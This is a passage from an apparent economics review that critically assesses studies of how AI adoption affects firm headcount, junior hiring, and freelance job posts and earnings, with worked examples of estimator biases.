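$ATT$ stands for the average treatment effect on the treated, and $G$ is a firm's adoption month. $Y_t(g)$ is log headcount after adopting in month $g$, and $Y_t(0)$ is what the same firms' log headcount would have been without adoption. Nobody can observe the second quantity, so the estimator fills it in with the growth of firms that have not adopted by month $t$. Leaving aside an adjustment for sector, the calculation is

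$$\widehat{ATT}(g,t) = E\left[\,Y_t - Y_{g-1} \mid G = g\,\right] - E\left[\,Y_t - Y_{g-1} \mid G > t\,\right]$$

Suppose high-intensity firms that adopt in March 2024 grow from 20 employees to 24 by March 2025, a rise of 0.182 log points. High-intensity firms that adopt only after March 2025 grow from 20 to 22 over the same months, a rise of 0.095 log points. The difference, 0.087 log points or about 9%, is the estimate for that pair of months. The authors repeat this for every adoption month and every later month, then average the results by the number of months since adoption.

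Unlike the Callaway–Sant'Anna estimator, an ordinary two-way fixed effects regression would also compare later adopters with firms that had already adopted AI. If AI makes early adopters grow for two years, that regression subtracts their continuing growth from the estimated effect on later adopters.

### The ten percent figure

High-intensity adopters had 10.2% more employees than the comparison firms (0.097 log points), with a 95% interval of roughly 5.5% to 15%. Their entry-level headcount was 12.0% higher. The estimate for low-intensity adopters was −0.6%, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

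Ramp's *Companies hire more after AI adoption*, a letter announcing the study, describes the result as 10% growth over two years. But 10.2% is an average over months 0 to 24, not the gain at the end. The estimates for individual months climb much higher:

| Months since adoption | Log points | Percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.003 | 0.3% |
| 3 | 0.020 | 2.0% |
| 6 | 0.071 | 7.4% |
| 12 | 0.188 | 20.7% |
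| 18 | 0.277 | 31.9% |
| 24 | 0.452 | 57.1% |

Linear interpolation between these points gives an unweighted average of about 0.19 log points, twice the headline figure. The headline figure is lower because it gives more weight to the early months, for which far more firms have data.

Very few firms can contribute to the last row. The data end in February 2026, and classifying a firm requires three months of spending, so the latest adopters in the sample started in December 2025. No comparison firms remain after November 2025, so the month-24 estimate must come from firms that adopted by November 2023, within a year of ChatGPT's release. The 57% gain among these early buyers is a poor guide to what later buyers should expect.

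The effects are small in numbers of people. For a firm with 27 employees, 10.2% is fewer than three people, and the 12.0% rise in entry-level staff is about one. The entry-level percentage is approximate because the authors add one to each count before taking logs, to keep firms with no junior staff in the sample. If a firm goes from two juniors to three, its junior staff grows by 50%, but adding one to each count reduces the measured increase to 33%.

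The low-intensity firms matter far more for total employment because they employed about 768,000 people before adoption, against about 44,000 at the high-intensity firms (both figures are the number of firms multiplied by average headcount). If the percentages apply to firms of every size, high-intensity adopters added about 4,500 jobs, while the 95% interval for low-intensity adopters runs from a loss of about 28,000 jobs to a gain of about 20,000. So even if we accept the causal reading, we don't know whether adopters as a whole employ more or fewer people because of AI.

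### Would these firms have grown anyway?

Kharazian and colleagues don't claim that firms adopt AI at random, but they argue that later adopters are the same kind of firm as earlier ones. Their graph of all adopters against later adopters shows the two groups growing at almost the same rate during the year before adoption. Adding controls for growth and other firm characteristics did little to improve this match. They also cite the pattern across groups, in which the firms that use AI most are the ones that grow. The gradual rise fits a learning curve in which firms need 6 to 12 months to reorganise around the tools.

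The graph is weaker evidence for parallel trends than it looks because it pools both intensity groups. Low-intensity firms, where the study finds no effect, make up about 95% of adopters' employment and so dominate an average of headcounts. For the high-intensity group alone, 3 of the 11 monthly estimates before adoption differ significantly from zero. If the months were independent, chance would produce three or more significant estimates only about 1.5% of the time. The true probability is higher because the same firms appear in each month, but parallel trends is still in some doubt for the group where the study finds an effect.

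A funding round could produce the same pattern even if AI had no effect. A start-up that has had 15 employees for a year might raise money in March, buy coding agents in April and have 30 employees by the following spring, while the later adopters in its comparison group raise money a year after it does. All of these firms would have flat headcount before adoption and so pass the pre-trend check, but the first start-up would then grow sooner because it was funded sooner. According to Ramp, a firm's source of funding predicts AI adoption better than its sector does, yet the preferred estimate adjusts only for sector.

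Cost savings also don't easily explain the size of the effect. At $33.67 a month, AI cost these firms about 0.3% of what they paid in salaries. If each 1% cut in price raises sales by 3%, the generous case in the earlier example, a firm needs to cut its unit costs by more than 3% before it has to hire 10% more people. That saving would be at least ten times its initial AI spending. Spending rose later, which lowers the required return, and AI may help a firm launch new products as well as make old ones more cheaply. A funding round is a more ordinary explanation, though a tenfold return is possible for a software company.

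The growth was spread across jobs, which also fits general expansion. High-intensity adopters had 10.3% more sales staff, 7.8% more administrators, 7.3% more engineers and 6.3% more customer service staff, and the authors saw no strong link between a job's exposure to AI and its growth. The best evidence for their reading comes from the Information sector, which includes software and media companies. Headcount there rose by 13.4%, with no failures before adoption. No other sector shows a statistically significant gain.

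A placebo test could separate the effect of AI from general growth. Ramp could date each firm's adoption of another product, such as design software or a payroll service, by the same rule of three months at $100, and run the same comparison. If headcount also climbs after firms start buying design software, most of the AI result is probably growth that would have happened anyway. Adding the dates of funding rounds would be a more direct check.

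Ramp's letter advises young people choosing between two similar employers to pick the one that uses AI, because it is more likely to grow. That may be sound advice whatever causes the growth, but it doesn't imply that a slow-growing firm would start hiring if it bought more AI.

### Errors from how the study measures and dates adoption

The intensity measure divides spending after adoption by headcount before it, so it can overstate the intensity of growing firms. A firm with 20 employees that pays $25 a month for each person's AI tools has an intensity of $25 if its headcount stays the same. If it grows to 24, 27 and 30 employees in the first three months after adoption and buys tools for all of them, its intensity is $33.75, although it spends no more per person. The bias from actual hiring is probably small, since headcount had risen by only about 2% by month 3. Hiring plans could matter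 more, because a firm that expects to double in size may buy tools for its future employees in advance.

Regression to the mean could also affect the estimates through the same formula. A firm whose headcount is unusually low in the month before adoption gets a higher intensity score, and the study measures its later growth from that same month. A quick rebound would show up in the estimates soon after adoption, but those are close to zero.

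The adoption date can create a further bias. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, demonstrated it for researchers rather than firms. An earlier study had dated each researcher's adoption of AI to the first month in which a detector flagged one of their abstracts, and had reported that output rose afterwards. If each paper has a probability $p$ of triggering the detector, a month with $n$ papers triggers it with probability

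$$q(n) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

The first detection therefore tends to come in a productive month. The previous month, by definition, contains no flagged paper, so it tends to be unproductive, and later output looks high by comparison even if nothing has changed. In simulations with no true effect, the usual test showed a significant rise 99.8% of the time. When Renault and colleagues replaced the AI detector with a search for the words "data", "paper" or "find", they got an average rise of 0.37 log points, almost the same as the 0.36 from their replication of the original method.

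Ramp's rule also makes detection depend on a firm's size. It takes five $20 subscriptions to reach the $100 threshold, so a firm with four can be counted as an adopter just because it hires one more person. The bias that Renault and colleagues describe probably explains little of the result in its original form, because headcount is much steadier than a researcher's monthly output. That bias also produces an immediate jump followed by a plateau, whereas Ramp's estimates start near zero and climb for two years. A growth spurt that pushes a firm over the threshold and then continues is more worrying, because it would produce a climbing path. The pre-trend check would detect the spurt if it began well before adoption, but not if the two began together.

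### A study that finds fewer junior employees

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, also use Revelio's data and define junior staff as those in the same two lowest levels of its seniority scale. In the May 2026 version, they find that firms that adopt AI end up with fewer juniors.

They identified adopters from job posts. Starting with 199 million posts, they used keywords to find 603,152 that mentioned generative AI, then a language model to pick out 131,845 that sought someone to build the technology into the firm's own work. By March 2025, 10,433 of their 281,111 firms had advertised at least one such "integrator" job. These adopters had 546 employees on average, five times as many as non-adopters.

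Junior employment at adopters moved in parallel with junior employment at non-adopters from 2015 to 2022, then fell about 9% behind within six quarters. Senior employment at adopters had been growing faster for years and continued to. A Callaway–Sant'Anna estimate, which aligns firms by the date of their first integrator post, shows no significant difference in the eight quarters before the post and an 8% fall in junior employment eight quarters after it.

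The fall came from reduced hiring. Adopters hired 4.0 fewer juniors per quarter, while 1.1 fewer juniors left. Hosseini and Lichtinger describe the drop in hiring as about 80%, but they divide it by 5.06, the average number of juniors hired per quarter across all firms, most of which are far smaller than the adopters. Their descriptive statistics imply that a typical adopter hired about 15 juniors a quarter, so the reduction is closer to 25%. The smaller figure also fits the employment result much better, since a net loss of 2.9 juniors a quarter for six quarters is about 8% of the roughly 226 juniors at an average adopter.

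Their design has a clear advantage over Ramp's because a further regression compares juniors with seniors at the same firm in the same quarter. This removes anything that affects the whole firm equally, such as a funding round or a bad year. The gap is again about 9%. They also found no sign that adopters' junior employment had reacted more strongly to earlier interest-rate surprises.

The timing is harder to explain, because junior employment at adopters began to fall behind in the first quarter of 2023. Before then, only about 30 firms a month had posted their first integrator job, and fewer than 5% of eventual adopters had posted one. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over soon. If so, firms that first posted in 2024 should have been losing juniors well before they posted, but the event study shows no such decline on average. The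 early timing could still fit with that result if the earliest adopters account for most of the initial fall. Otherwise, something else may have affected this kind of firm in early 2023.

Dating adoption by a job post also brings back the problem of detection, because firms that post more jobs are more likely to be detected. About 0.066% of all posts are for integrators, so at that rate a firm with 100 posts has a 6% chance of appearing as an adopter and a firm with 1,000 posts has a 48% chance. Firms are therefore more likely to be counted as adopters while they are hiring heavily, and the slowdown afterwards may partly be a return to normal. But a hiring boom should have raised employment before the first post, and the flat path of employment in the eight quarters before it suggests that this isn't the main explanation.

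### Where the two studies disagree

For larger firms, the two sets of results are compatible. Ramp's low-intensity adopters had 1.7% fewer entry-level staff than their comparison firms, with a 95% interval from −5.1% to +1.8%. This is an average over two years, while the 8% fall in Hosseini and Lichtinger's event study is the gap at the end of two years. If that gap opened steadily from the second quarter after adoption, it averaged about 3%, well inside Ramp's interval. The staff mix at the low-intensity firms also shifted in the same direction, with the entry-level share down 0.5 percentage points and the share of managers and above up 0.7 points.

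The conflict arises from Ramp's 1,664 high-intensity firms, where entry-level staff grew faster than other staff. Hosseini and Lichtinger's method would miss most firms like these. A company with 27 employees that buys everyone a chatbot subscription has no reason to advertise for an integrator, so the method would count it as a non-adopter, and its growth would make the adopters look slightly worse. When Kharazian and colleagues use never-adopters instead of later adopters as the comparison, entry-level headcount is 11.5% higher at high-intensity firms and 4.4% higher at low-intensity ones. These results are further from Hosseini and Lichtinger's, so the choice of comparison group can't explain the conflict.

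The findings may conflict partly because some firms respond to AI before they adopt it. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a payroll study that compares occupations rather than adopters, cites Chandar and Klein Teeselink's (2026) argument that comparisons of adopters with non-adopters are hard to interpret for four reasons: firms choose whether to adopt, researchers measure adoption poorly, firms anticipate AI's effects, and adoption by some firms affects others, as when adopters take sales from rivals. Suppose ChatGPT's release made most technology-minded firms cautious about hiring juniors, including those not yet paying for AI. Ramp's later adopters would have been cautious too, so comparing early with late adopters would cancel out the effect. Hosseini and Lichtinger compare adopters with a broad set of firms that mostly do other kinds of work, so their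 estimate would include it.

Evidence from other adopters is mixed. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) found no adverse effect on employment at European firms that adopted AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that only 2% of firms in the US Census Bureau's survey linked AI to employment reductions. Yet firms that used AI in their business functions and invested in it operationally tended to show employment declines, the reverse of Ramp's finding that heavier users grow. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also point to recent evidence that start-ups built around AI have leaner and more senior teams, which is hard to reconcile with a rising entry-level share at small firms that use AI heavily.

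### How many firms have adopted AI?

Poor measurement matters because firms that look like non-adopters may be using AI already. Estimates of the share of firms that have adopted it differ by a factor of about twenty, depending on what counts:

| What counts as adoption | Period | Share of firms |
|---|---|---|
| At least one job post for an AI integrator | to March 2025 | 3.7% |
| AI adoption inferred from job posts | late 2025 | about 6% |
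| Firm reports using AI in any business function (Census) | December 2025 to May 2026 | 17–20% |
| Three months of at least $100 in AI payments (Ramp–Revelio sample) | to December 2025 | 26% |
| Executive reports that the firm uses AI, four countries | November 2025 to January 2026 | 69% |
| Executive reports that the firm uses AI, US only | November 2025 | about 78% |

The 6% comes from Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job site. The 69% comes from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. The 26% understates the share of Ramp's customers that pay for AI, because the sample leaves out firms that adopted AI before Ramp had enough of their payment history. In Ramp's own index, the share is above half.

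The estimates differ partly because the sources count firms and define AI use differently. The Census figure gives a five-person shop the same weight as a large employer, which lowers it because large employers use AI more. Until November 2025, the survey also asked only about AI used to produce goods or services, which left out firms that used it only for bookkeeping. Executives are better placed than most respondents to know about use anywhere in the company, and may answer yes if a single department uses a chatbot. Payment records miss free accounts, and job posts miss firms that adopt AI without hiring anyone to install it.

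If the executives are right, most of the firms that Hosseini and Lichtinger class as non-adopters were probably using some AI by late 2025. Many of the later adopters in the Ramp study were probably also using it before their first qualifying payment. If so, Hosseini and Lichtinger mainly compare firms that hire people to integrate AI with firms that use it more casually, and the Ramp study compares firms that already pay for AI with firms that may be using it for free.

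## Job posts on freelance platforms

Studies of freelance platforms compare kinds of work rather than kinds of firm, so they don't have to determine which firms have adopted AI. Researchers sort job posts by type of work and check whether posts for work ChatGPT can do, such as writing, fell by more after its release in November 2022 than posts for work it can't do. For graphic design, the cut-off is the release of the first public image generators. Three studies used this method on the first 8 to 12 months after ChatGPT's release, and all found that posts for work AI can do fell by around a fifth or a quarter relative to other posts.

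### The first year after ChatGPT

Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, collected posts from July 2021 to July 2023 on a large platform that they don't name. Clients there tag each post with the skills they want, and a clustering program grouped the tags that often appear together. Of the resulting categories, Demirci and colleagues used eight:

- "manual-intensive" work: data entry, video services and audio services
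- "automation-prone" work: writing, engineering, and software, app and web development
- image work: graphic design and 3D modelling

Posts for automation-prone work fell 21% relative to manual-intensive work in the eight months after ChatGPT's release. This estimate comes from a difference-in-differences regression on the logarithm of weekly posts in each category and country, with fixed effects for weeks and for each pair of category and country. The relative fall was 30% for writing, 21% for software and 10% for engineering. With two newer estimators, including the Callaway–Sant'Anna method, the overall fall is nearer 16%. Posts for image work fell 17% in the year after July 2022, or 13% if the comparison stops at ChatGPT's release.

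Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, used much finer categories. They took 1.6 million jobs posted between September 2021 and August 2023, set image work aside, and grouped the rest into 1,082 submarkets with similar skill requirements. They matched each skill tag to the closest occupation in an index of exposure to language models, and counted a submarket as exposed if its average score was above a cut-off. Posts in exposed submarkets fell by 0.221 log points relative to the others, or about 20%. The fall grew over time and was larger in the most exposed third of submarkets (23%) than in the middle third (17%), both measured against the least exposed third. They found no effect when they repeated the analysis with ChatGPT's release dated a year earlier, so the result isn't just an end-of-year dip.

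The two studies have closely matching results, but they may not be independent, because both may have used data from the same platform. Neither study names its platform, but one dataset has 2,712 skill tags and the other has 2,719, and they cover almost the same two years.

Liu and colleagues also found that bids fell by less than posts, so the average remaining post attracted more bidders. In programming submarkets, posts fell about as much as in other exposed submarkets, but bids fell much less. The difference came from existing freelancers moving into programming, rather than from new arrivals. Presumably they moved because ChatGPT helped them write code. The move was concentrated among people who had earned money on the platform before. Among them, those who had bid only on exposed work raised the programming content of the jobs they bid on by 11 percentage points relative to those who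 had bid only on less exposed work. A bid doesn't show that the freelancer could do the job, though. Such moves are a good reason to measure demand by posts, since a freelancer who switches from writing to coding doesn't change how many writing jobs clients advertise.

Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and losers of generative AI*, sorted posts into 116 skill clusters and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label each cluster as substitutable by AI, complementary to it or unaffected. The posts, over 3 million from one global platform, covered about a year on each side of ChatGPT's release, according to the Complexity Science Hub's *How Is Generative AI Impacting the Freelance Job Market?* Demand for substitutable skills such as writing and translation fell 20–50% relative to the trend it would otherwise have followed, while total demand on the platform rose because the other clusters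 grew. The review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, which shares two authors with this study, evidently takes its 20–50% range from it, so the review is not separate evidence for that range.

The University of Copenhagen's *AI creates new winners and losers in the labour market* reports that substitutable work fell by an average of about 24% relative to all other work. The falls of over 50% were in narrow niches, namely "about us" pages for websites and articles about real estate. Posts for machine learning, chatbot development and more creative text and video work increased. AI created some of that demand, so part of the 24% gap comes from growth in other work rather than lost work.

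GPT-4o's labels may partly reflect the outcome they were supposed to predict, because the model came out in 2024 and its training data probably included discussion of which freelance jobs ChatGPT was hurting. Liu and colleagues used a score based on the abilities each occupation requires, which is less open to this problem.

### How the choice of categories changes the result

In the data that Demirci and colleagues used, average log posts fell in all six categories after ChatGPT's release, including the three that are supposed to be hard to automate. Data entry fell as much as engineering. The paper reports average log posts for each category before and after, which is enough to redo the comparison with a different baseline:

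| Fall in posts relative to | Writing | Software, app and web | Engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three manual-intensive categories | 30% | 21% | 10% |
| Data entry only | 22% | 11% | none |
| Video services only | 34% | 25% | 16% |

Writing posts fell a lot in every row. The estimate for software more than doubles between the second row and the third, and the one for engineering depends entirely on the baseline. None of the rows is clearly right. Some data entry is easy to automate, which would make the estimates in the second row too low. Video services grew from 2.9% to 3.9% of posts, and if that growth had causes unrelated to AI, the estimates in the third row are too high.

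Having only six categories also makes chance harder to rule out. If ChatGPT had no effect and the categories fell by different random amounts, the three automation-prone ones would still have the three largest falls one time in 20, because there are 20 ways to choose three categories from six. The actual ranking was less clear-cut, since engineering tied with data entry. The regression uses 39,528 observations, but they are repeated measurements of the same six categories across 61 countries and 108 weeks. Liu and colleagues have far more separate markets, but they classed 85% of them as exposed, which leaves 165 for comparison.

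Demirci and colleagues left translation out of the calculation because tools like Google Translate had already affected it, and blockchain work because that industry was in a slump. They also dropped social media marketing, search engine optimisation and statistical analysis because posts in those categories had been on a different path before ChatGPT. They report that leaving out the marketing and statistics categories, along with legal and accounting work, made little difference. But Teutloff and colleagues report a large fall for translation, so the 21% may be low as an average for everything ChatGPT can do.

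The two studies that may use data from the same platform disagree about image work. Liu and colleagues found no change in image posts between July and November 2022. Their 95% interval, about −8% to +8%, excludes the 13% fall that Demirci and colleagues found for roughly the same months.

The disagreement may come from how the regression weights countries. Demirci and colleagues gave each of the 61 countries equal weight, so a country with three graphic design posts a week counts as much as one with 300. They also report each category's share of all posts, which lets us compare totals. Image work rose from 27.6% of posts before the image generators to 30.2% afterwards, while manual-intensive work rose from 12.2% to 13.5%, so the total number of image posts fell by only about 1% relative to manual-intensive work. The same calculation for writing after ChatGPT gives a fall of 28%, close to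 the regression's 30%. Demirci and colleagues report that their results hold when they combine the countries, but these shares suggest that the fall in image work would be much smaller than 17%. I would therefore treat the writing result as solid and the image result as weak, at least for 2022 and 2023.

### Shocks that hit the whole platform

A difference-in-differences estimate removes the effect of anything that reduces posts in all categories by the same percentage. Suppose a platform raises its fees and loses 10% of posts in every category, while ChatGPT removes a further 22% of writing posts. Data entry posts drop from 100 to 90 and writing posts from 100 to 70. The estimate of ChatGPT's effect is correct, because 70 is 22% below 90. But if the higher fee mainly deterred clients with small jobs, and writing jobs tended to be small, some of the 22% gap would be due to the fee.

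The same problem arises with the wider economy. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and technology companies cut back, which could have reduced demand for software much more than demand for data entry. Liu and colleagues' test with a false date of November 2021 can't detect this because the slump came later. They also compared exposed submarkets only with their own earlier trend, and the results imply an average fall of over a quarter in the nine months after ChatGPT's release. The fall relative to less exposed work was about 20%, which suggests that other work on the platform was weakening too.

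Demirci and colleagues used Google searches such as "ChatGPT writing" to try to link the decline more directly to ChatGPT. Posts in a category fell by a further 8% for each one-standard-deviation rise in such searches for that category. But searches pairing ChatGPT with manual-intensive work stayed near zero throughout, so the search data mostly divide the categories into the same two groups as before and add limited new evidence.

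Posts in narrow niches are better evidence against a general slump. Posts for "about us" pages, which ChatGPT could write passably from the day it came out, fell by half while posts for more creative writing increased. It is hard to see how higher interest rates or fees would cause both changes. Real-estate articles are a less convincing example because the housing market also slowed as mortgage rates rose.

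### Upwork posts and ChatGPT conversations

The studies above stop in 2023 or soon after. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, November 2026) extends the evidence to mid-2026 by comparing what people ask ChatGPT to do with what clients post on Upwork. Three of the six authors work for OpenAI and three for Upwork.

Instead of an exposure score, they measure how much people use ChatGPT for each kind of work:

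$$\text{AI intensity}_c = \frac{\text{share of ChatGPT conversations in category } c \text{, second half of 2025}}{\text{share of Upwork posts in category } c \text{, first half of 2023}}$$

A value above one means the category takes up a larger share of ChatGPT use than it did of freelance demand. If people are using ChatGPT in place of freelancers, categories above one should have lost share on Upwork and those below one should have gained. Of 63 categories, 43 fit this pattern. Of the other 20, six were above one but gained share, and 14 were below one but lost share. Content writing fits best. Its share of ChatGPT use was about three times its original share of Upwork posts, and its posts fell more than twice as fast as posts across the platform.

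Chin and colleagues conclude that there is no simple substitution pattern. That is fair, but if each category had an even chance of fitting the pattern, 43 or more of the 63 would fit well under 1% of the time. Regression to the mean also weakens the pattern. A category that happened to have unusually many posts in early 2023 gets a low intensity score, because those posts are in the denominator, and then loses share as posts return to normal. It ends up among the 14 exceptions even if AI had no effect on it.

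The comparison can't show how much freelance work there is in total, because shares always add up to 100%. Suppose a platform has 1,000 posts, 100 of them for writing. If clients add 250 posts for building AI applications, writing drops from 10% of posts to 8%, even though the number of writing posts is the same. When a platform shrinks, a category's share can rise even if its number of posts stays the same. Chin and colleagues report that video and animation posts grew by about a third relative to the whole marketplace. They don't give the total number of posts, but the total must have fallen, because content writing fell at twice the total's rate. If the total fell by a quarter, the number of video and animation posts did not change.

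The researchers also did not link the two datasets by user, so they can't tell whether the clients who stopped posting writing jobs were the people using ChatGPT to write. The conversations came from consumer accounts and included personal tasks. Someone who asks for a wedding speech, for example, adds to writing's share of ChatGPT conversations but probably would not have hired a freelancer.

Consumer accounts also miss much of the AI that businesses use. This matters most for programming, because developers often use dedicated coding tools, and none of that use is in the data. Web development's share of Upwork posts fell by 1.98 percentage points between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, the largest recent loss of any category. Yet it made up only 0.46% of ChatGPT conversations, so on the intensity measure it looks like work that people don't give to AI. AI coding doesn't obviously explain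 the loss either, since mobile development, which is similar work, gained 2.27 points over the same period.

### What a post leaves out

Most job posts never lead to paid work. Demirci and colleagues found that clients awarded as few as 25% of them. Before ChatGPT, the average exposed submarket in Liu and colleagues' data had 47 posts and about 6 completed jobs a month, or one completed job for every seven or eight posts.

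Completed jobs fell by less than posts did, by 0.102 log points against 0.221. Liu and colleagues add one to each count before taking logs, which shrinks the measured change when counts are small, so the true fall in completed jobs was probably 10–13%. The average exposed submarket lost about ten posts a month but fewer than one completed job. Clients who were less serious about hiring may have been the quickest to try ChatGPT instead. The 20% fall in posts therefore overstates how much work freelancers on this platform lost, perhaps by a factor of two.

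AI can also increase the number of posts. In a randomised experiment, the economists Emma Wiles and John Horton offered some employers on a large online labour market an AI-written first draft of their job post. Those employers posted more jobs but did not make more hires. As such tools spread, a post becomes weaker evidence that the client intends to hire, and hires on a platform could fall while the number of posts held steady. This is a bigger problem for comparisons over several years, such as the one from 2023 to 2025 on Upwork. It matters less for comparisons between categories, provided that clients use the tools equally in all of them.

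A count of posts also gives a $30 product description the same weight as a $3,000 website. Liu and colleagues found that posts fell by about 26% in low-budget submarkets and 17% in high-budget ones. The published version of *Who is AI replacing?* (Demirci and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that the automation-prone jobs that remained were more complex and better paid. Clients' spending may therefore have fallen less than the number of posts.

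Liu and colleagues estimate that the total value of completed work fell by 0.315 log points, which seems to contradict this, but the estimate is hard to interpret because they add one dollar to each submarket's monthly total before taking logs. A submarket that goes from $1,000 to nothing therefore counts as a fall of 6.9 log points. If 2% of submarkets did that, the average would drop by 0.14, nearly half of the reported effect, even if those submarkets made up very little of total spending.

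Job-post data are of little use for studying individual clients. Demirci and colleagues' final sample has 1.2 million posts from about 542,000 employers, an average of just over two each, and Liu and colleagues found clients' activity too sporadic to follow over time. Researchers therefore can't use these records to distinguish clients who switched to ChatGPT from those who had only one job to offer or who kept hiring the same freelancer directly.

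## Freelancers' earnings, moves and prices

Job posts show what clients ask for, but not whether the people who used to do the work now earn less, have moved into another field or have left. Several studies therefore track individual freelancers. They consistently find that writers and translators got less work after ChatGPT's release. They provide much less evidence about prices, even though some of their results look like price changes.

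### Writers on Upwork

*The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) uses the public Upwork profiles and job histories of 79,322 freelancers, each working in a single occupation. The data run from January 2022 to April 2023, only five months after ChatGPT's release. After the release, freelancers who offered writing, editing and proofreading had 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less, compared with freelancers in less affected occupations. Freelancers in design and image work lost about as much after the first image generators came out in 2022.

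The 2% figure is probably far too low as an estimate of the percentage fall in jobs. In a typical month, 82% of these freelancers started no job, and zero has no logarithm, so Hui and colleagues used the inverse hyperbolic sine, which equals zero at zero and behaves like a logarithm for large numbers. Going from one job to none lowers it by 0.88. If the number of writers getting one job a month fell from 18 in every 100 to 16, jobs would fall by 11%, but the average of the transformed variable would fall by only 0.018, which looks like a 2% fall. As a robustness check, the researchers also ran a Poisson regression, which models the average number of jobs directly. It implies a fall of about 14%, with a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 24%. For image work, the same check implies a fall of 5%, but the interval is too wide to support a conclusion.

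A related problem is that the size of the earnings estimate depends on the currency unit. Writers became 1.2 percentage points less likely to get any work in a given month, and months in which income drops to zero add more to the measured fall if income is in cents rather than dollars. Switching to cents would add about 0.012 × ln(100), or 0.055, to the measured fall, raising it from 5.2% to about 11% without changing anyone's income. The estimate also shrinks to 3.5% and loses statistical significance without the control variables, which include each freelancer's past income and number of jobs. The direction of the result is credible, but the 5.2% figure isn't reliable enough to use in a forecast as a measured pay cut.

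The transformed number of jobs fell by 0.041 for writers with Upwork's "Top Rated" badge and by 0.017 for those without it. Hui and colleagues take this as suggestive evidence that AI hurt the best freelancers more, but top-rated freelancers probably had more jobs to begin with. If AI removes a tenth of everyone's work, a group in which 30 of every 100 people have a job each month loses three jobs, while a group in which 10 of every 100 have one loses one job. The transformed measure then falls three times as much for the first group, even though both lost the same share of their work.

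### Translators, web developers and the inflection point

Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2023), in *AI and Jobs: Has the Inflection Point Arrived?*, followed freelancers on an unnamed platform for longer, to October 2023. They matched translators with construction designers who had similar experience, prices and ratings before ChatGPT's release (2,276 people in total), and did the same for web developers (3,139 people). Between May–October 2022 and January–October 2023, relative to the construction designers, translators' accepted jobs fell by 9% and their earnings by 30%, while web developers' accepted jobs rose by 6.4% and their earnings by 66%.

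Translators' and developers' earnings moved much more than their jobs did, but the large earnings effects come mostly from months without work, which these regressions include. The average share of a translator's accepted jobs that were in translation, which counts as zero in an empty month, fell by 5.7 points. If that mostly reflects additional empty months, and a typical job paid about $275, each such month lowers log earnings by about 5.6. Multiplying 5.6 by the 5.7-point fall gives a drop in log earnings of 0.32, compared with the reported 0.353. The same arithmetic accounts for about four-fifths of the developers' gain. Translators' prices may also have fallen and developers' prices risen, but these estimates are poor evidence of either change.

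The choice of construction design as the comparison group affects these results more than any other decision. Qiao and colleagues repeated the analysis for eleven more kinds of work, and ten of the thirteen gained relative to construction design. Photographers gained the most, which a text chatbot is unlikely to have caused. A simpler explanation is that construction design was shrinking for unrelated reasons, perhaps because interest rates had risen. If its freelancers lost 0.10 log points of work for such reasons, the web developers' gain of 0.06 becomes a loss of 0.04, and the translators' loss doubles. I would therefore trust the ranking, with translation and writing at the bottom, more than the claim that developers gained. In the job-post data of Demirci and colleagues, software work fell relative to their own comparison group.

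To explain why the same technology could help one group and hurt another, Qiao and colleagues built a model of $n$ freelancers who compete to sell the same service. AI can do a share $a$ of the tasks in each job. This cuts a freelancer's cost per job from $c$ to $(1-a)c$, but it also lowers $S(a)$, the most that any client would pay, because some clients start using AI themselves. The price is $S(a)$ minus $b$ times the total number of jobs sold. When each freelancer chooses the most profitable number of jobs, that number is

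$$q = \frac{S(a)-(1-a)c}{b(n+1)}$$

A small improvement in AI raises $q$ if the saving in cost, $c$, is larger than the fall in what clients will pay, $|S'(a)|$. On the assumption that $S$ falls faster and faster as AI improves, there is a single inflection point. Better AI increases freelancers' work and profit before that point and reduces them after it.

Take nine freelancers, a cost of $40 per job without AI, and $S(a) = 100 - 80a^2$:

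| Share of tasks AI can do | Jobs per freelancer (index) | Price per job | Profit per freelancer (index) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | $46.00 | 100 |
| 25% | 108 | $36.50 | 117 |
| 50% | 100 | $26.00 | 100 |
| 75% | 75 | $14.50 | 56 |

The inflection point in this example is at 25%. The price falls throughout, even while freelancers are benefiting. Revenue per freelancer also falls by about 14% between the first two rows, but costs fall by more. A platform would therefore record lower prices and earnings for freelancers who were better off.

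The evidence for the inflection point is weak. Qiao and colleagues treat OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023 as a second improvement in AI. Their model predicts that no market will go from losing work to gaining it, and none did. But only three markets had lost work after the first release, and if each had been equally likely to gain or lose after the second, there would have been a one-in-eight chance that all three kept losing. Four other markets went from gaining to losing, but none of their declines in jobs after GPT-4 is significant at the 5% level. The model is useful for thinking about why effects differ, but it doesn't identify where the inflection point lies for any occupation, as Qiao and colleagues acknowledge.

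### Freelancers who change field

Both studies measure changes of field poorly. Qiao and colleagues count only jobs in a person's main field, so if a translator replaces every lost translation job with paid editing, their measure includes the lost jobs but not the new ones. About a third of the translators' jobs were already outside translation.

Yiu, Seamans and colleagues (2026), in *Worker Repositioning and Technological Change*, study these moves using Upwork's internal records of freelancers who were already on the site when ChatGPT came out. They compare freelancers whose earlier work was more exposed to AI with those whose work was less exposed. The more exposed freelancers shifted away from their previous fields and bid on higher-value contracts. Highly skilled freelancers were less likely to cut back, change field or bid on higher-value contracts. The authors' explanation is that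 these freelancers have more to lose by giving up specialised skills.

*Strategic Responses to Technological Change*, an earlier version from May 2025, seems to contradict the published result, finding that freelancers targeted lower-value jobs where more competitors arrived. It also found that they bid on fewer jobs overall, and that where demand fell, they changed field or withdrew from the platform. The two results can both hold, because the finding about lower-value jobs covers only the response to new competition, while the published result is an average over everything that came with exposure. Freelancers may sensibly respond differently to a crowded market than to a shrinking one.

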